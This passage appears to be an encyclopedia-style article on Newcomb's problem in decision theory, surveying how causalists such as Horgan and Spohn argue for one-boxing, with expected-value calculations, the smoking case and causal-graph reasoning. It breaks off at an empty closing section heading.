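# Causalist arguments for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem

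## Newcomb's problem and the causalist case for two boxes

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

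| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent also knows that the predictor is seldom wrong. Nozick required only "enormous confidence" in the prediction. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets the predictor's accuracy at 99 percent, which makes the arithmetic easier.

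People tend to find the answer obvious, but they disagree about what it is. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection with the same title, Spencer quotes Nozick's report that friends and students split almost evenly, with each half thinking the other silly. In a later survey of professional philosophers, about 55 percent took a side, and roughly 60 percent of those were two-boxers.

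Two theories of rational choice have developed around this split. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by how good an outcome the agent should expect given that the agent performs it. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by the outcomes the agent can expect it to cause. Philosophers usually pair EDT with one box and CDT with two. A causalist holds that evidence an act gives about things it does not influence is not, in general, a reason for or against the act. Most causalists take both boxes, but a few take one and hope to collect the million without giving up that principle. The detailed case for two boxes shows what they have to change.

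### Two calculations

EDT works with conditional probabilities. For each act A, the agent goes through the states S that the world might be in, multiplies the desirability of doing A in S by the probability of S given A, and adds up the results:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(A & S)

Let desirability be dollars. The million is 99 percent likely given one-boxing and 1 percent likely given two-boxing, so:

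V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor can be much less accurate than this. If the accuracy is r, one box is worth $1,000,000r and two boxes are worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000r, so one box is worth more when r is above 0.5005. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, a short defence of two-boxing from 1981, states the same threshold as a difference in probability. One box wins on this reckoning if it makes the million more probable than two boxes do by more than 0.001. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, uses a predictor who is right only 60 percent of the time. At the payoffs above, one box is then worth $600,000 and two boxes $401,000.

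A causalist refuses to let the probability of the million change between the two lines. The money is in the box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now will move it. So let p be the probability, whatever it is, that the million is there, and use the same p for both acts:

One box: $1,000,000p

Two boxes: $1,000,000p + $1,000

Under causal decision theory (CDT), taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the probability p that the opaque box contains the million. *Can you control the past?* uses the example of p = 1 percent, which makes one-boxing worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Two-boxing is also worth $11,000 under EDT, because 1 percent is the probability of the million given two-boxing. For an agent who expects to take both boxes, the two theories therefore differ only on the value of one-boxing, which is $990,000 under EDT and $10,000 under CDT.

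The causalist can also argue for two-boxing without probabilities. In each column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every state, and an agent who knows this seems to need no further information.

Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that either way she has more fun if she doesn't study, and that she therefore shouldn't study. She ignores the effect of studying on whether she passes. In letters on Newcomb's problem reported by Scientific American (1974), many readers similarly objected that the dominance argument assumes the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which they are not in this case. Causalists reply that causal independence is what matters,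 and that two-boxing does not affect what is in the box, whereas studying makes passing more likely. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, points out that this argument does not even depend on when the prediction is made. The argument requires only that the act has no influence on the prediction, and placing the prediction in the past just makes that lack of influence vivid.

A further argument in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* involves a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and knows what is inside. The friend has agreed to signal which choice would be better for the agent. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent can follow her advice without looking at the signal, or even without having such a friend. This argument is harder to dismiss than the table, because it means that a one-boxer knowingly goes against what any fully informed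 adviser would recommend. It also has the odd implication that an agent who follows EDT would rather not learn what is in the box, and would pay the predictor £500 to keep quiet about it.

### The counterfactual in the formula

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper built this reasoning into a general theory of choice. The key idea came from Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, which bears the date 1972: in the formula for expected utility, put the probability of a counterfactual where the conditional probability used to be. With "A □→ S" for "if I did A, S would obtain", the formula becomes:

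U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × D(A & S)

Stalnaker argued that deliberation compares what will happen if I act with what would happen if I did something else. An act can be a sign of a desirable state without contributing to it, and "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for the act. He accepted that a two-boxer should afterwards bet against finding the million, and that a one-boxer should bet on finding it. But he thought this gave the two-boxer no cause for regret, since a different choice would have changed the fair odds but not whether the million was there.

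Dorst explains how Gibbard and Harper derive two-boxing from the formula. They count a state as causally independent of a choice between two acts when it would hold under one act if and only if it would hold under the other. They argue that the million meets this condition because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. So "if I took one box, the million would be there" and "if I took both, the million would be there" are either both true or both false. They therefore have the same probability, the p of the earlier calculation, and taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead.

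The argument now depends on how one reads the counterfactual, and ordinary English does not require the reading that Gibbard and Harper need. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about getting a full eight hours' sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. It sounds true that if this person had got up at six, they would have gone to bed at ten. Read the same way, if the agent took only one box, the predictor would have foreseen it. The paper still allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate the other reading, on which the prediction stays as it was.

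They have a good reason to stipulate it, because they want U to measure what an act achieves. That requires imagining that the agent performs the act and changing only what the act influences, which does not include the prediction. If the prediction may vary with the imagined act, the probabilities in U move back towards the conditional ones. Dorst shows that the same formula then favours one box if the predictor is right in all nearby possible worlds. Lewis says explicitly that only ordinary, forward-running counterfactuals persuade him. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, reviews the founding texts and finds counterfactuals in all the main versions of the theory. Even Brian Skyrms, who distrusted such conditionals because they are ambiguous, accepted them once he had regimented them to hold fixed whatever lies outside the agent's influence. Holding the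 prediction fixed is therefore a substantive commitment of the standard theory, and a causalist who wants to defend one-boxing may ask whether it is compulsory.

### The smoking case

Intuitions about a near-infallible predictor are strange to consult, but causalists can offer a more familiar case. In the 1950s it became common knowledge that smokers get cancer far more often than other people. Tobacco companies promoted the explanation that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. This explanation is false, but suppose it were true. Smoking would be harmless, and the gene would be a common cause, making smoking and cancer correlated even though neither affects the other. Should someone who enjoys smoking and believes this explanation quit?

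*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has a worked example. The pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer costs 10, so the four possible outcomes run from 1 (smoking, no cancer) through 0 (neither) and −9 (both) down to −10 (cancer without the smoking). The probability of cancer is 0.8 given that the agent smokes and 0.2 given that the agent abstains. EDT then compares:

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

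V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

So the agent should abstain. But if we hold the probability of cancer fixed at q, smoking is worth 1 − 10q and abstaining is worth −10q, so smoking is better by 1 whatever q is.

This case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the pleasure of smoking in place of the $1,000 and freedom from cancer in place of the million. Yet abstaining looks much less sensible than one-boxing. The abstainer gives up a real pleasure to improve the evidence about their genes, without changing the genes themselves. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, called this "an irrational policy of managing the news", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* draws the same distinction between an efficacious act and a merely auspicious one. Many people who are torn about the boxes find the distinction persuasive here. Stalnaker had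 already used a mixed version, in which the smoker thinks it equally likely that the correlation comes from a gene and that smoking causes cancer. Only the probability that smoking would cause cancer should then affect the decision, not the part of the correlation due to the gene.

Defenders of EDT reply that the gene works by producing a desire, and the smoker can already feel whether the desire is there. That feeling is the evidence of the gene, and acting on it adds no further evidence, so the two conditional probabilities are equal and EDT permits smoking. But the same reasoning tends to make EDT recommend two boxes in Newcomb's problem, which means losing the million. The agent's beliefs and desires are plausibly a common cause of the choice and the prediction, and an agent who knows them learns nothing more about the prediction from the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy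 recounts that Ellery Eells argued along these lines that EDT itself leads to two-boxing.

A causalist argument for one-boxing must therefore also permit smoking in the standard case, where the gene is the common cause and smoking does no harm. An argument that supports one-boxing but rules out smoking amounts to EDT in practice. Spohn accepts this test. He now favours one-boxing but still advises the person with the gene to smoke, and he cites that advice as his ground for calling himself a causalist. He adds that two-boxing cannot define CDT, since Eells also arrived at two-boxing from the evidential side.

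### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Despite the strength of the case for two boxes, a causalist might want a way out of it, mostly because one-boxers make more money. With a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. One-boxers have long taunted their opponents with this difference, asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis answered that two-boxers never had the chance to choose a million. By the time they acted, the box was empty, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to call the irrationality "pre-rewarded", so that nobody would think it caused the payment. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares the problem to a choice between two buttons labelled "dark" and "blonde". Pressing the one that matches your hair pays a thousand if you are dark and a million if you are blonde. Nearly everyone who presses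 "blonde" leaves rich, but a dark-haired person would gain nothing by copying them.

On this view, comparing averages lumps together people who had different opportunities. If we sort agents by what was in the opaque box, two-boxers are always $1,000 richer than one-boxers in the same position. Spencer reports that Arif Ahmed would instead sort agents by the outcomes whose probability, by their own estimate, varies with what they intend to do. All agents then fall into a single class, in which one-boxers are richer on average. Spencer raises the good objection that, on Ahmed's measure, we could improve a poor person's opportunities by deluding them about the rewards of hard work.

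Lewis called the exchange a standoff, because an evidentialist can consistently deny that a predictor could ever reward irrationality in this way. Suppose the predictor announced a million for whichever choice EDT condemns. That choice would then have the best expected outcome, so EDT would no longer condemn it, and the set-up would be contradictory. *Richness and rationality* also argues that the taunt leaves the debate open, and lists Terence Horgan, a one-boxer, among those who agree. A causalist who favors one-boxing therefore needs an argument about the choice itself, beyond the fact that one-boxers end up richer.

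Causalists may grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that someone who foresees the problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, since the predictor will respond to the disposition and fill the box. But they still insist that leaving the $1,000 behind is irrational when the time comes to choose. Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976 and for most of that time had accepted Lewis's answer that the problem rewards irrationality. By 2012 that answer sounded "self-pitying" to him, and he thought it a poor sort of rationality that complains when irrationality is rewarded. His dissatisfaction alone doesn't give two-boxers an argument for one-boxing.

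A causalist who is dissatisfied with the case for two boxes can change any of three steps in it. Horgan changes the counterfactual, and weighs the acts by conditionals that let the past prediction vary with the choice. Spohn changes when the decision happens and what it causes. In his account, the agent has made up their mind before the predictor acts, and that state of mind causes both the prediction and the taking of the box. Huw Price and others revise the notion of dependence. As Spencer describes the version by Price and Yang Liu, either the million depends causally on the choice, because causation is partly a matter of the agent's own perspective, or it is a mystery why causal dominance should govern rational choice.

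## Horgan: counterfactuals that let the past prediction vary with the choice

Terence Horgan keeps Gibbard and Harper's formula and disputes only how to read the counterfactuals in it. He builds on Lewis's account, on which "if I did A, S would obtain" is true when S obtains in the nearest possible world where I do A, meaning the one most similar to the actual world. But worlds can be similar in different respects, so it is often vague which one is nearest, and people resolve the vagueness differently in different contexts.

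Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, illustrates this with two people on top of a tall building that has no safety net. One tells the other, "If you were to jump, you would die." The other replies that she has no death wish, so if she were to jump, there would be a net. Both seem right. The first speaker holds fixed the absence of a net, and the second holds fixed her own wish to live.

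Lewis thought that we usually speak as the first person does. On this standard resolution, we keep the past as it was, suppose that the present is different, and work out what would follow. The second person's remark is a backtracking counterfactual, a claim that if the present were different, the past would have been different too. Lewis accepted that the backtracking resolution is appropriate in some contexts, but he denied that Newcomb's problem is one of them. Craig's *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) traces this denial to Lewis's view that nothing the agent does now affects whether the million is in the box.

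### The 1981 argument

In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, Horgan (1981) argued that the problem calls for backtracking. As Craig explains the proposal, the nearest world is the one that keeps the predictor accurate, even if its past doesn't quite match the actual past. Suppose the agent in fact takes one box and finds the million. In the nearest world where the agent takes both, the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. So if the agent had taken both boxes, they would have got $1,000, not $1,001,000 as Lewis says.

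The predictor may be wrong, so the formula needs a probability for each counterfactual. If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, the agent is 99 percent confident that the actual prediction is right. If it is right, the nearest world for either act is one where the predictor foresaw that act. If it is wrong, we assume that it is also wrong in the nearest world for either act. "If I took one box, the million would be there" then has a probability of 0.99, and "if I took both, the million would be there" has a probability of 0.01. The expected value is therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so one-boxing is the better choice with no change to the formula.

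Craig compares this to a payoff table proposed by Ferejohn, which sorts the outcomes by whether the prediction is right:

| | Prediction right (0.99) | Prediction wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act is better in both columns, so the dominance argument no longer applies. But a causalist can object that states are supposed to be things the act does not influence, and the agent's act does influence whether the prediction is right. If the predictor forecast two boxes, taking one makes the forecast wrong. Craig follows Steven Brams in accepting the table on the ground that the predictor doesn't control when it is right, but for a causalist the agent's control is what matters.

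Horgan therefore needs a reason to prefer the backtracking resolution. He starts from the agent's near-certainty that the actual prediction is right, which doesn't depend on any belief about which act the agent will perform. Worlds where the prediction is wrong are thus almost certainly not actual, and Horgan concludes that a practical decision should ignore them. The backtracking resolution does this. If the actual prediction is right, the standard resolution instead evaluates the act the agent doesn't perform at a world where the prediction is wrong.

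Horgan called this a meta-level argument, meaning that it supports a reading of the counterfactuals without using any counterfactuals. He thought two-boxers had no comparable argument, because they could only repeat that the agent would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever is in the opaque one, and this is true only on the standard resolution.

### Is this more than the evidential calculation?

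The two values above are the same as those EDT gives, so Horgan may seem to have only restated the evidential argument. Two critics raised related concerns in the 1980s, and Craig reports both exchanges.

Isaac Levi objected that a predictor whose forecasts usually come true need not be reliable about people who take one box. Suppose it forecasts two boxes for 900 of 1,000 players and one box for the other 100, and that 90 percent of each group do as forecast. Then 180 players take one box, and half of them find the box empty. Horgan replied by stipulating that nearly all past one-boxers got the million, that nearly all past two-boxers got only $1,000, and that the agent knows this. Craig notes that Nozick had already described the earlier players this way. The stipulation answers Levi, but it makes Horgan's argument look less independent of EDT, since he had to add that a correct prediction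 is highly probable given either act.

Ellery Eells argued that Horgan's reasoning is circular. He thought that calling the agent's certainty "independent" of the act must mean that the prediction would be right whichever act the agent performed, which already assumes backtracking. Horgan had a good reply to the charge of circularity. By "independent" he meant that the agent can infer that the prediction is almost certainly right without using any premise about which act they will perform or how probable either act is.

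The argument still has a gap, because the agent's confidence that the actual prediction is right doesn't explain why we should preserve its accuracy and let the contents of the opaque box change. The agent will perform only one of the acts, so the world used to evaluate the other act is not actual on either resolution. That world must differ from the actual one either in whether the prediction is right or in what the box contains.

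Dorst offers an argument that might fill the gap. An agent who thought the predictor was often wrong in nearby worlds could hardly be confident that it is right in this one, so a confident agent must think it reliable across nearby worlds. But a predictor can be right in the vast majority of nearby worlds and still be wrong in the nearest world where the agent chooses differently. On the standard resolution, we should expect this of a good predictor.

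Eells also proposed a reading on which the nearest world may differ from the actual one only in ways that the act causes. One-boxing would then come out best only if there were backward causation. Horgan and Craig replied that Eells had given no reason to treat all counterfactual dependence as causal. Dorst gives an example of non-causal dependence. If he goes to the zoo today, then a year ago he was one year away from going to the zoo, and if he stays at home, he wasn't. This fact about the past depends on his choice without backward causation. But it is just a redescription of today's visit, whereas putting money in a box is an ordinary event with its own causes.

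Gallow has since developed a theory close to Eells's proposal. His "causal counterfactuals" hold fixed everything that the supposed act doesn't causally influence. This is hard to do if the laws of nature are deterministic, because a different choice then seems to require either a violation of the laws or different initial conditions for the universe. Lewis accepted the violation, and Cian Dorr accepts the different initial conditions. A one-boxer might welcome Dorr's view, since letting the prediction vary seems less strange if the whole past varies anyway. But Gallow avoids both options by giving up the standard logical principle that if a supposition has two consequences, it also has any consequence that follows necessarily from the two together. The prediction then stays fixed without backtracking or a violation of the laws, so the formula again recommends taking both boxes.

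Gallow also shows, with a case adapted from Arif Ahmed, that backtracking can give bad advice. An agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that the universe began in a particular state. The first of two bets pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise. The second pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise. The agent should obviously take the first. But if choosing differently would have meant a different beginning, an agent about to take the first bet must think that the second would have paid $11, and an agent about to take the second must think that the first would have paid nothing. Either way, the formula recommends the second bet.

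Horgan can avoid this problem because his argument doesn't allow backtracking in every case. He argues that the agent should ignore worlds that are almost certainly not actual. Here those include every world with a different beginning, so his argument favours the first bet. However, this reply chooses what to hold fixed by what the agent knows, whereas a causalist would choose it by what the agent can influence. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment sides with the causalist and evaluates an option at worlds that match the actual one in all the facts that the decision doesn't causally affect. A causalist who states the theory this way doesn't need to settle how ordinary English counterfactuals work.

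### The stalemate over power

By 1985, Horgan had concluded in *Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate* that the debate was a "hopeless stalemate". He now framed the debate in terms of what the agent has the power to do. A 2025 blog post by thiagovscoelho quotes his two arguments, both of which assume that the agent is certain the prediction is right.

According to the two-boxer, the opaque box is either full or empty. If it is full, the agent has the power to get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque box, but not to get $1,000 or nothing. If it is empty, the agent has the power to get $1,000 by taking both or nothing by taking only the opaque box. Either way, taking both gets the better of the outcomes within the agent's power.

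The one-boxer starts from the agent's knowledge that they will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000. The agent can know this without knowing which they will do. The one-boxer concludes that the agent lacks the power to falsify the prediction. But the agent can still perform either act, and so has the power to get $1,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. The agent lacks the power to bring about the other two outcomes, $1,001,000 and nothing.

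Each argument is valid on its own notion of power. The two-boxer assumes that agents can't change what is in the box, and the one-boxer assumes that they can't make the prediction wrong. Horgan saw no neutral way to choose between these notions, but he tried to make the one-boxer's more vivid with the example of a hungry prisoner who faces execution tomorrow. The transparent box holds a delicious meal. If the predictor forecast that the prisoner would take only the opaque box, it put a note in that box that will make the authorities cancel the execution. The prisoner is certain that the forecast is right. Horgan suspected that most two-boxers would "swallow hard and choose one box", then complain about the missed meal.

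He may well be right about what they would do. But thiagovscoelho objects that making the correct choice frightening doesn't make it incorrect, and the stakes seem to explain much of the reaction. A prisoner who was only slightly unsure that two-boxing is rational might still give up a meal when the alternative is death. That caution would be sensible, but it wouldn't support either notion of power.

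Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much by allowing that two-boxers can consistently refuse to look for a justification that avoids counterfactuals. He replies that they shouldn't be allowed to refuse, because the dispute is about how to read the counterfactuals, and that in a case like the prisoner's their refusal would be disastrous. But two-boxers deny that taking the meal makes the prisoner any worse off, since the note is either in the box or not. Craig's second point is the "why ain'cha rich?" argument with higher stakes. He uses Horgan's argument for a theological purpose, to defend the view that God would have believed differently if people had chosen differently, so that divine foreknowledge leaves them free.

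### Accepting the counterfactuals and taking both boxes

John Martin Fischer argues that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals. He first made the argument in 1994 and restated it in a review of a book by Jordan Howard Sobel (Fischer 2001). In his view, agents can only bring about worlds that continue the actual past, and only what happens in those worlds gives them reasons to act. The million is either in the box in all of these worlds or in none of them. Either way, the agent does better by taking both boxes, even if the predictor would have foreseen it if the agent had chosen differently.

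Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, replied that this combination is inconsistent. If an agent can choose an option, and a certain world would be actual if they chose it, then surely they can bring about that world by choosing that option. The agent in Newcomb's problem can choose either option. Given the backtracking counterfactuals, one-boxing would lead to a world where the predictor put in the million, and two-boxing to a world where it didn't. The agent can therefore bring about either world, although at most one of them shares the actual past.

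In his 2001 reply to Carlson, Fischer describes someone who can't bring himself to pick up a snake because of a traumatic event in his youth. His picking one up would show that the event had never happened, but it doesn't follow that he can reach a world without the trauma. The example is of limited help with Newcomb's problem because this person can't choose to pick up the snake, whereas Newcomb's agent can choose either option. Fischer's more general answer is that the worlds an agent can reach need not be the nearest ones in which the agent performs the act. This is consistent, but oddly it requires the two-boxer to evaluate one-boxing at a world that, by the two-boxer's own account, would not be actual if the agent took one box. A one-boxer can reasonably ask why that world should matter.

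Fischer's answer also depends on whether the predictor could err. If it could but never does, he takes both boxes. If it could not, no reachable world contains a mistaken prediction, so the dominance argument fails and he takes one. Sobel objects that the agent then has no choice to make, since only one act can continue the actual past. Fischer replies that people can still deliberate when they don't know which act is open to them. Horgan doesn't need to distinguish the two cases, because his argument requires only near-certainty that the prediction is correct.

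### Knowledge without counterfactuals

In *Newcomb's Problem Revisited* (2015), Horgan stopped relying on counterfactuals and appealed instead to act-independent knowledge, which is knowledge the agent has independently of any evidence about which act they will perform. In the standard problem, the agent knows in this way that they will very probably act as predicted. Horgan thought this made it rational to disregard the outcomes in which the prediction is wrong, but he could not show that rationality requires disregarding them.

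Horgan concluded that Newcomb's problem is a "deep antinomy of practical reason". He thought that being practically rational includes both maximizing expected utility and choosing the dominant act, and that the two conflict here. The publisher's summary of his *Essays on Paradoxes*, which reprints the paper, presents the problem in the same way. Horgan still takes one box, because he expects to regret either choice and would rather regret leaving $1,000 behind than regret being the kind of person for whom the predictor leaves the box empty. This explains his choice but gives a two-boxer no reason to change their mind.

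thiagovscoelho denies that anyone can have the knowledge Horgan describes. To know that I will act as predicted, he argues, I must infer it from what the prediction was and what I will do, and the second premise is about my act. But people often know that two things match without knowing either of them. Someone with a reliable thermometer knows that its reading is close to the temperature before looking at it.

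He anticipates that a known mechanism might link the prediction to the act, and poses a dilemma. If the mechanism bypasses deliberation, the agent has no real decision to make. If deliberation makes a difference, the agent can't know in advance that the prediction will match the result. The second half doesn't follow, because deliberation can determine what someone does and still be predictable. A predictor's long record of success with people who deliberated carefully gives the agent good evidence that it can predict this deliberation too.

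### Does Horgan's argument forbid smoking?

Act-independent knowledge makes the smoking case awkward for Horgan. In the earlier example, the probability of cancer is 0.8 for those who smoke and 0.2 for those who abstain. Say that an agent's act "matches" their health if they smoke and get cancer or abstain and stay healthy. The probability of a match is 0.8 however likely the agent is to smoke, so the agent can know it without any evidence about which act they will perform. If we treat a match as Horgan treats a correct prediction, smoking has a value of −7 and abstaining −2, the same as in EDT, so the agent should abstain.

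Craig describes a similar case from Nozick, in which a man knows that one of two men was his father and that one of them had a fatal hereditary disease. The disease also inclines people to intellectual work. The son slightly prefers graduate school to baseball, valuing it 5 more whichever man was his father. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball in order to avoid the evidence of disease. Yet if we preserve the correlation as Horgan preserves the predictor's accuracy, the healthy man would probably have been the son's father had the son played baseball.

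Horgan could reply that 0.8 is far from the near-certainty his argument requires. But a stronger gene would remove this difference, and a causalist would still advise smoking. He could also borrow the evidentialist's reply that smokers can already feel the desire to smoke. José Luis Bermúdez, whom thiagovscoelho quotes, supports this reply by arguing that agents must know their own preferences to face the problem. If the reply is right, smokers no longer have act-independent knowledge of a match. The predictor's record would still support a match if it includes people who knew their own minds equally well.

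The reply lets Horgan recommend both smoking and one-boxing, but it also lets a defender of EDT recommend both. Horgan's view and EDT disagree with standard CDT in the same case, where smoking remains correlated with cancer even after smokers have taken into account everything they know about themselves. Standard CDT still recommends smoking in that case, because smoking does no harm, while Horgan's 1981 argument favours abstaining. His later preference about regrets also favours abstaining, if he applies it in the same way, because someone who would rather regret a missed pleasure than regret having the gene will not smoke.

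## Spohn: the decision as a common cause of the choice and the prediction

Wolfgang Spohn, a former two-boxer, argues for one-boxing while holding the past fixed. On his account, the agent's decision comes before the prediction and influences it. This influence runs forward in time, so a causalist can take it into account. An earlier version of the argument appears in his *Dependency Equilibria*.

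### Deciding before acting

Spohn introduces the idea with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 for intending, by midnight tonight, to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make the agent feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm, and the agent would happily accept that for $10,000. A brain-reading device, the cerebroscope, checks for the intention, and the reward depends only on its reading. By noon the device has already taken its reading, so drinking will bring only the sickness. An agent who foresees this seems unable to form the intention, and the device will detect pretending.

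Spohn thinks the puzzle looks insoluble because decision theorists use the word "choice" for both a state of mind and an act. He separates the two in a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The action node represents what the agent does, and the decision node represents the beliefs, desires and intention that settle what the agent does. A decision can then have effects other than the act. Spohn points out that people's faces and gestures often reveal what they intend, and he says his whole argument depends on such side effects being possible.

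If the agent decides at noon, the decision comes too late to affect the cerebroscope, and the agent should not drink the toxin. But the scientist asked for a decision before midnight. An early decision to drink causes both the reward and the drinking, and $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness, so the agent should decide early to drink. At noon the agent then drinks the toxin without further thought. Spohn uses "decided" in a strong sense that excludes even the thought that one might reconsider.

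### Two graphs for Newcomb's problem

The predictor's success needs a causal explanation. According to a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. Neither the prediction nor the act causes the other, so they must have a common cause.

In Ellery Eells's graph, an unknown earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act. The factor can influence the act only through the decision. Agents who know their own decision therefore learn nothing more about the prediction from the act, so Eells concludes that EDT recommends taking both boxes. He originally assumed that the effects of a common cause become independent once that cause is held fixed. In *Common causes and decision theory*, he and a co-author drop this assumption and defend EDT by appealing to the nature of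 rational deliberation.

In Spohn's graph, the decision itself, rather than an unknown factor, causes both the act and the prediction. He calls this suggestion "shamefully simple". If the predictor reads the decision correctly 99 percent of the time, deciding to one-box gives the million a probability of 0.99, and deciding to two-box gives it 0.01. The two decisions therefore have the same expected values as in EDT, $990,000 and $11,000, but this calculation counts only what each decision causes.

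### Removing the decision from the graph

This calculation compares decisions, whereas standard CDT compares acts and uses a graph with no decision node. Spohn therefore has to convert his reflexive decision model, which includes the agent's own decision as one of the causes, into an ordinary decision model. His procedure, truncated reduction, has two steps.

The first step removes the decision node and adds arrows to record the correlations that the decision accounted for. Each cause of the decision gets an arrow to each of its effects. Any two effects also get an arrow between them, which in an ordinary reduction runs from the earlier to the later. This arrow shows only that the two effects are correlated because of the removed decision, not that one causes the other.

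The second step, truncation, deletes every arrow that ends at an action node. The agent is about to settle the act, and so shouldn't treat other variables as making it more or less likely. Spohn shares this step with the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

In Newcomb's problem the prediction comes before the act, so an ordinary reduction draws an arrow from the prediction to the act. This corresponds to writing their joint probability as:

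P(prediction) × P(act | prediction)

Truncation deletes the arrow and the second factor. The remaining factor, P(prediction), is the same for both acts. Suppose the two decisions were equally likely before we removed the decision node. The probability of the million is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. With other starting probabilities the amounts change, but two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more.

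Spohn stipulates that the arrow runs from the act to the prediction instead, even though the prediction comes first. The joint probability is now:

P(act) × P(prediction | act)

No arrow points to the act, so truncation removes only P(act) and leaves P(prediction | act). Since the agent does what they decided to do, this probability is 0.99 for a correct prediction and 0.01 for a wrong one.

| | Arrow after reduction | After truncation | One box | Two boxes |
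|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reduction | Prediction to act | Deleted | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Spohn's reduction | Act to prediction | Kept | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Spohn calls the backward arrow a "shadow arrow" left behind by the common cause, and doesn't take it to represent backward causation. He makes the stipulation because it shouldn't matter whether the prediction comes before or after the act. Suppose that the decision starts a slow chemical process in the brain and a device reads the result. If the reading comes after the act, an ordinary reduction has an arrow from the act to the reading, and truncation keeps it. If the reading comes before the act, the arrow runs the other way and truncation deletes it. The agent would then get different advice in the two cases, although the act has no effect on the reading in either.

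This is a good reason to treat the two cases alike, but it doesn't show how to treat them. An orthodox causalist can delete the arrow in both cases, because the act never influences the reading, and recommend taking both boxes whenever the reading takes place. Spohn says he had no alternative, since deleting the arrow loses the information that the act and the prediction have a common cause. But an orthodox causalist thinks the agent should ignore this information when choosing an act, so Spohn's stipulation begs the question. His real support comes from the comparison of decisions, and his stipulation is reasonable only if we should judge an act by what the decision to perform it would cause.

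### Smoking when the desire is harmful

In the standard smoking case, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Spohn treats the desire as the decision. Reduction replaces the decision with an arrow from the gene to smoking, and truncation then deletes that arrow. Smoking therefore doesn't change the probability of cancer, so an agent who enjoys smoking should smoke.

Spohn then describes a variant in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route other than smoking. The desire is then a common cause of smoking and cancer, just as the decision is a common cause of the act and the prediction in his graph for Newcomb's problem. On the earlier figures, wanting to smoke and smoking is worth −7, and doing neither is worth −2. Spohn concludes that a rational agent will neither want to smoke nor smoke. He thus lets a correlation count only when the agent's decision is its source.

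It matters here whether the agent can still avoid the desire. If the agent already has it, the probability of cancer is 0.8 whether or not they smoke. Smoking is still worth −7, but abstaining is now worth 0.8 × (−10) = −8, so a causalist would tell this agent to smoke. If an agent whose decision the predictor has already read is in the same position, Spohn's comparison doesn't help with the choice at the boxes.

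His advice also depends on which variables are in the graph. If we leave the gene out of the standard case, the desire and the cancer are still correlated, and the reduction results in an arrow from the earlier to the later. This is the graph of the variant, in which the agent should abstain. Someone who knows about the gene should include it, but Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor works. If the predictor relies on the agent's genes or upbringing, Eells's graph is correct, and Spohn's own procedure leads to two-boxing. It leads to one-boxing only if the predictor responds to the decision itself.

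One-boxing gains $979,000 if Spohn's graph is correct and loses $1,000 if Eells's is. An agent who doesn't know which is correct should therefore one-box if the probability of Spohn's graph is more than 1 in 980, or about 0.1 percent. Even a two-boxer who finds Spohn's account improbable might hesitate to give it a probability that low. The calculation assumes, however, that the agent has no separate decision left to make after the prediction.

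### Decisions that are not interventions

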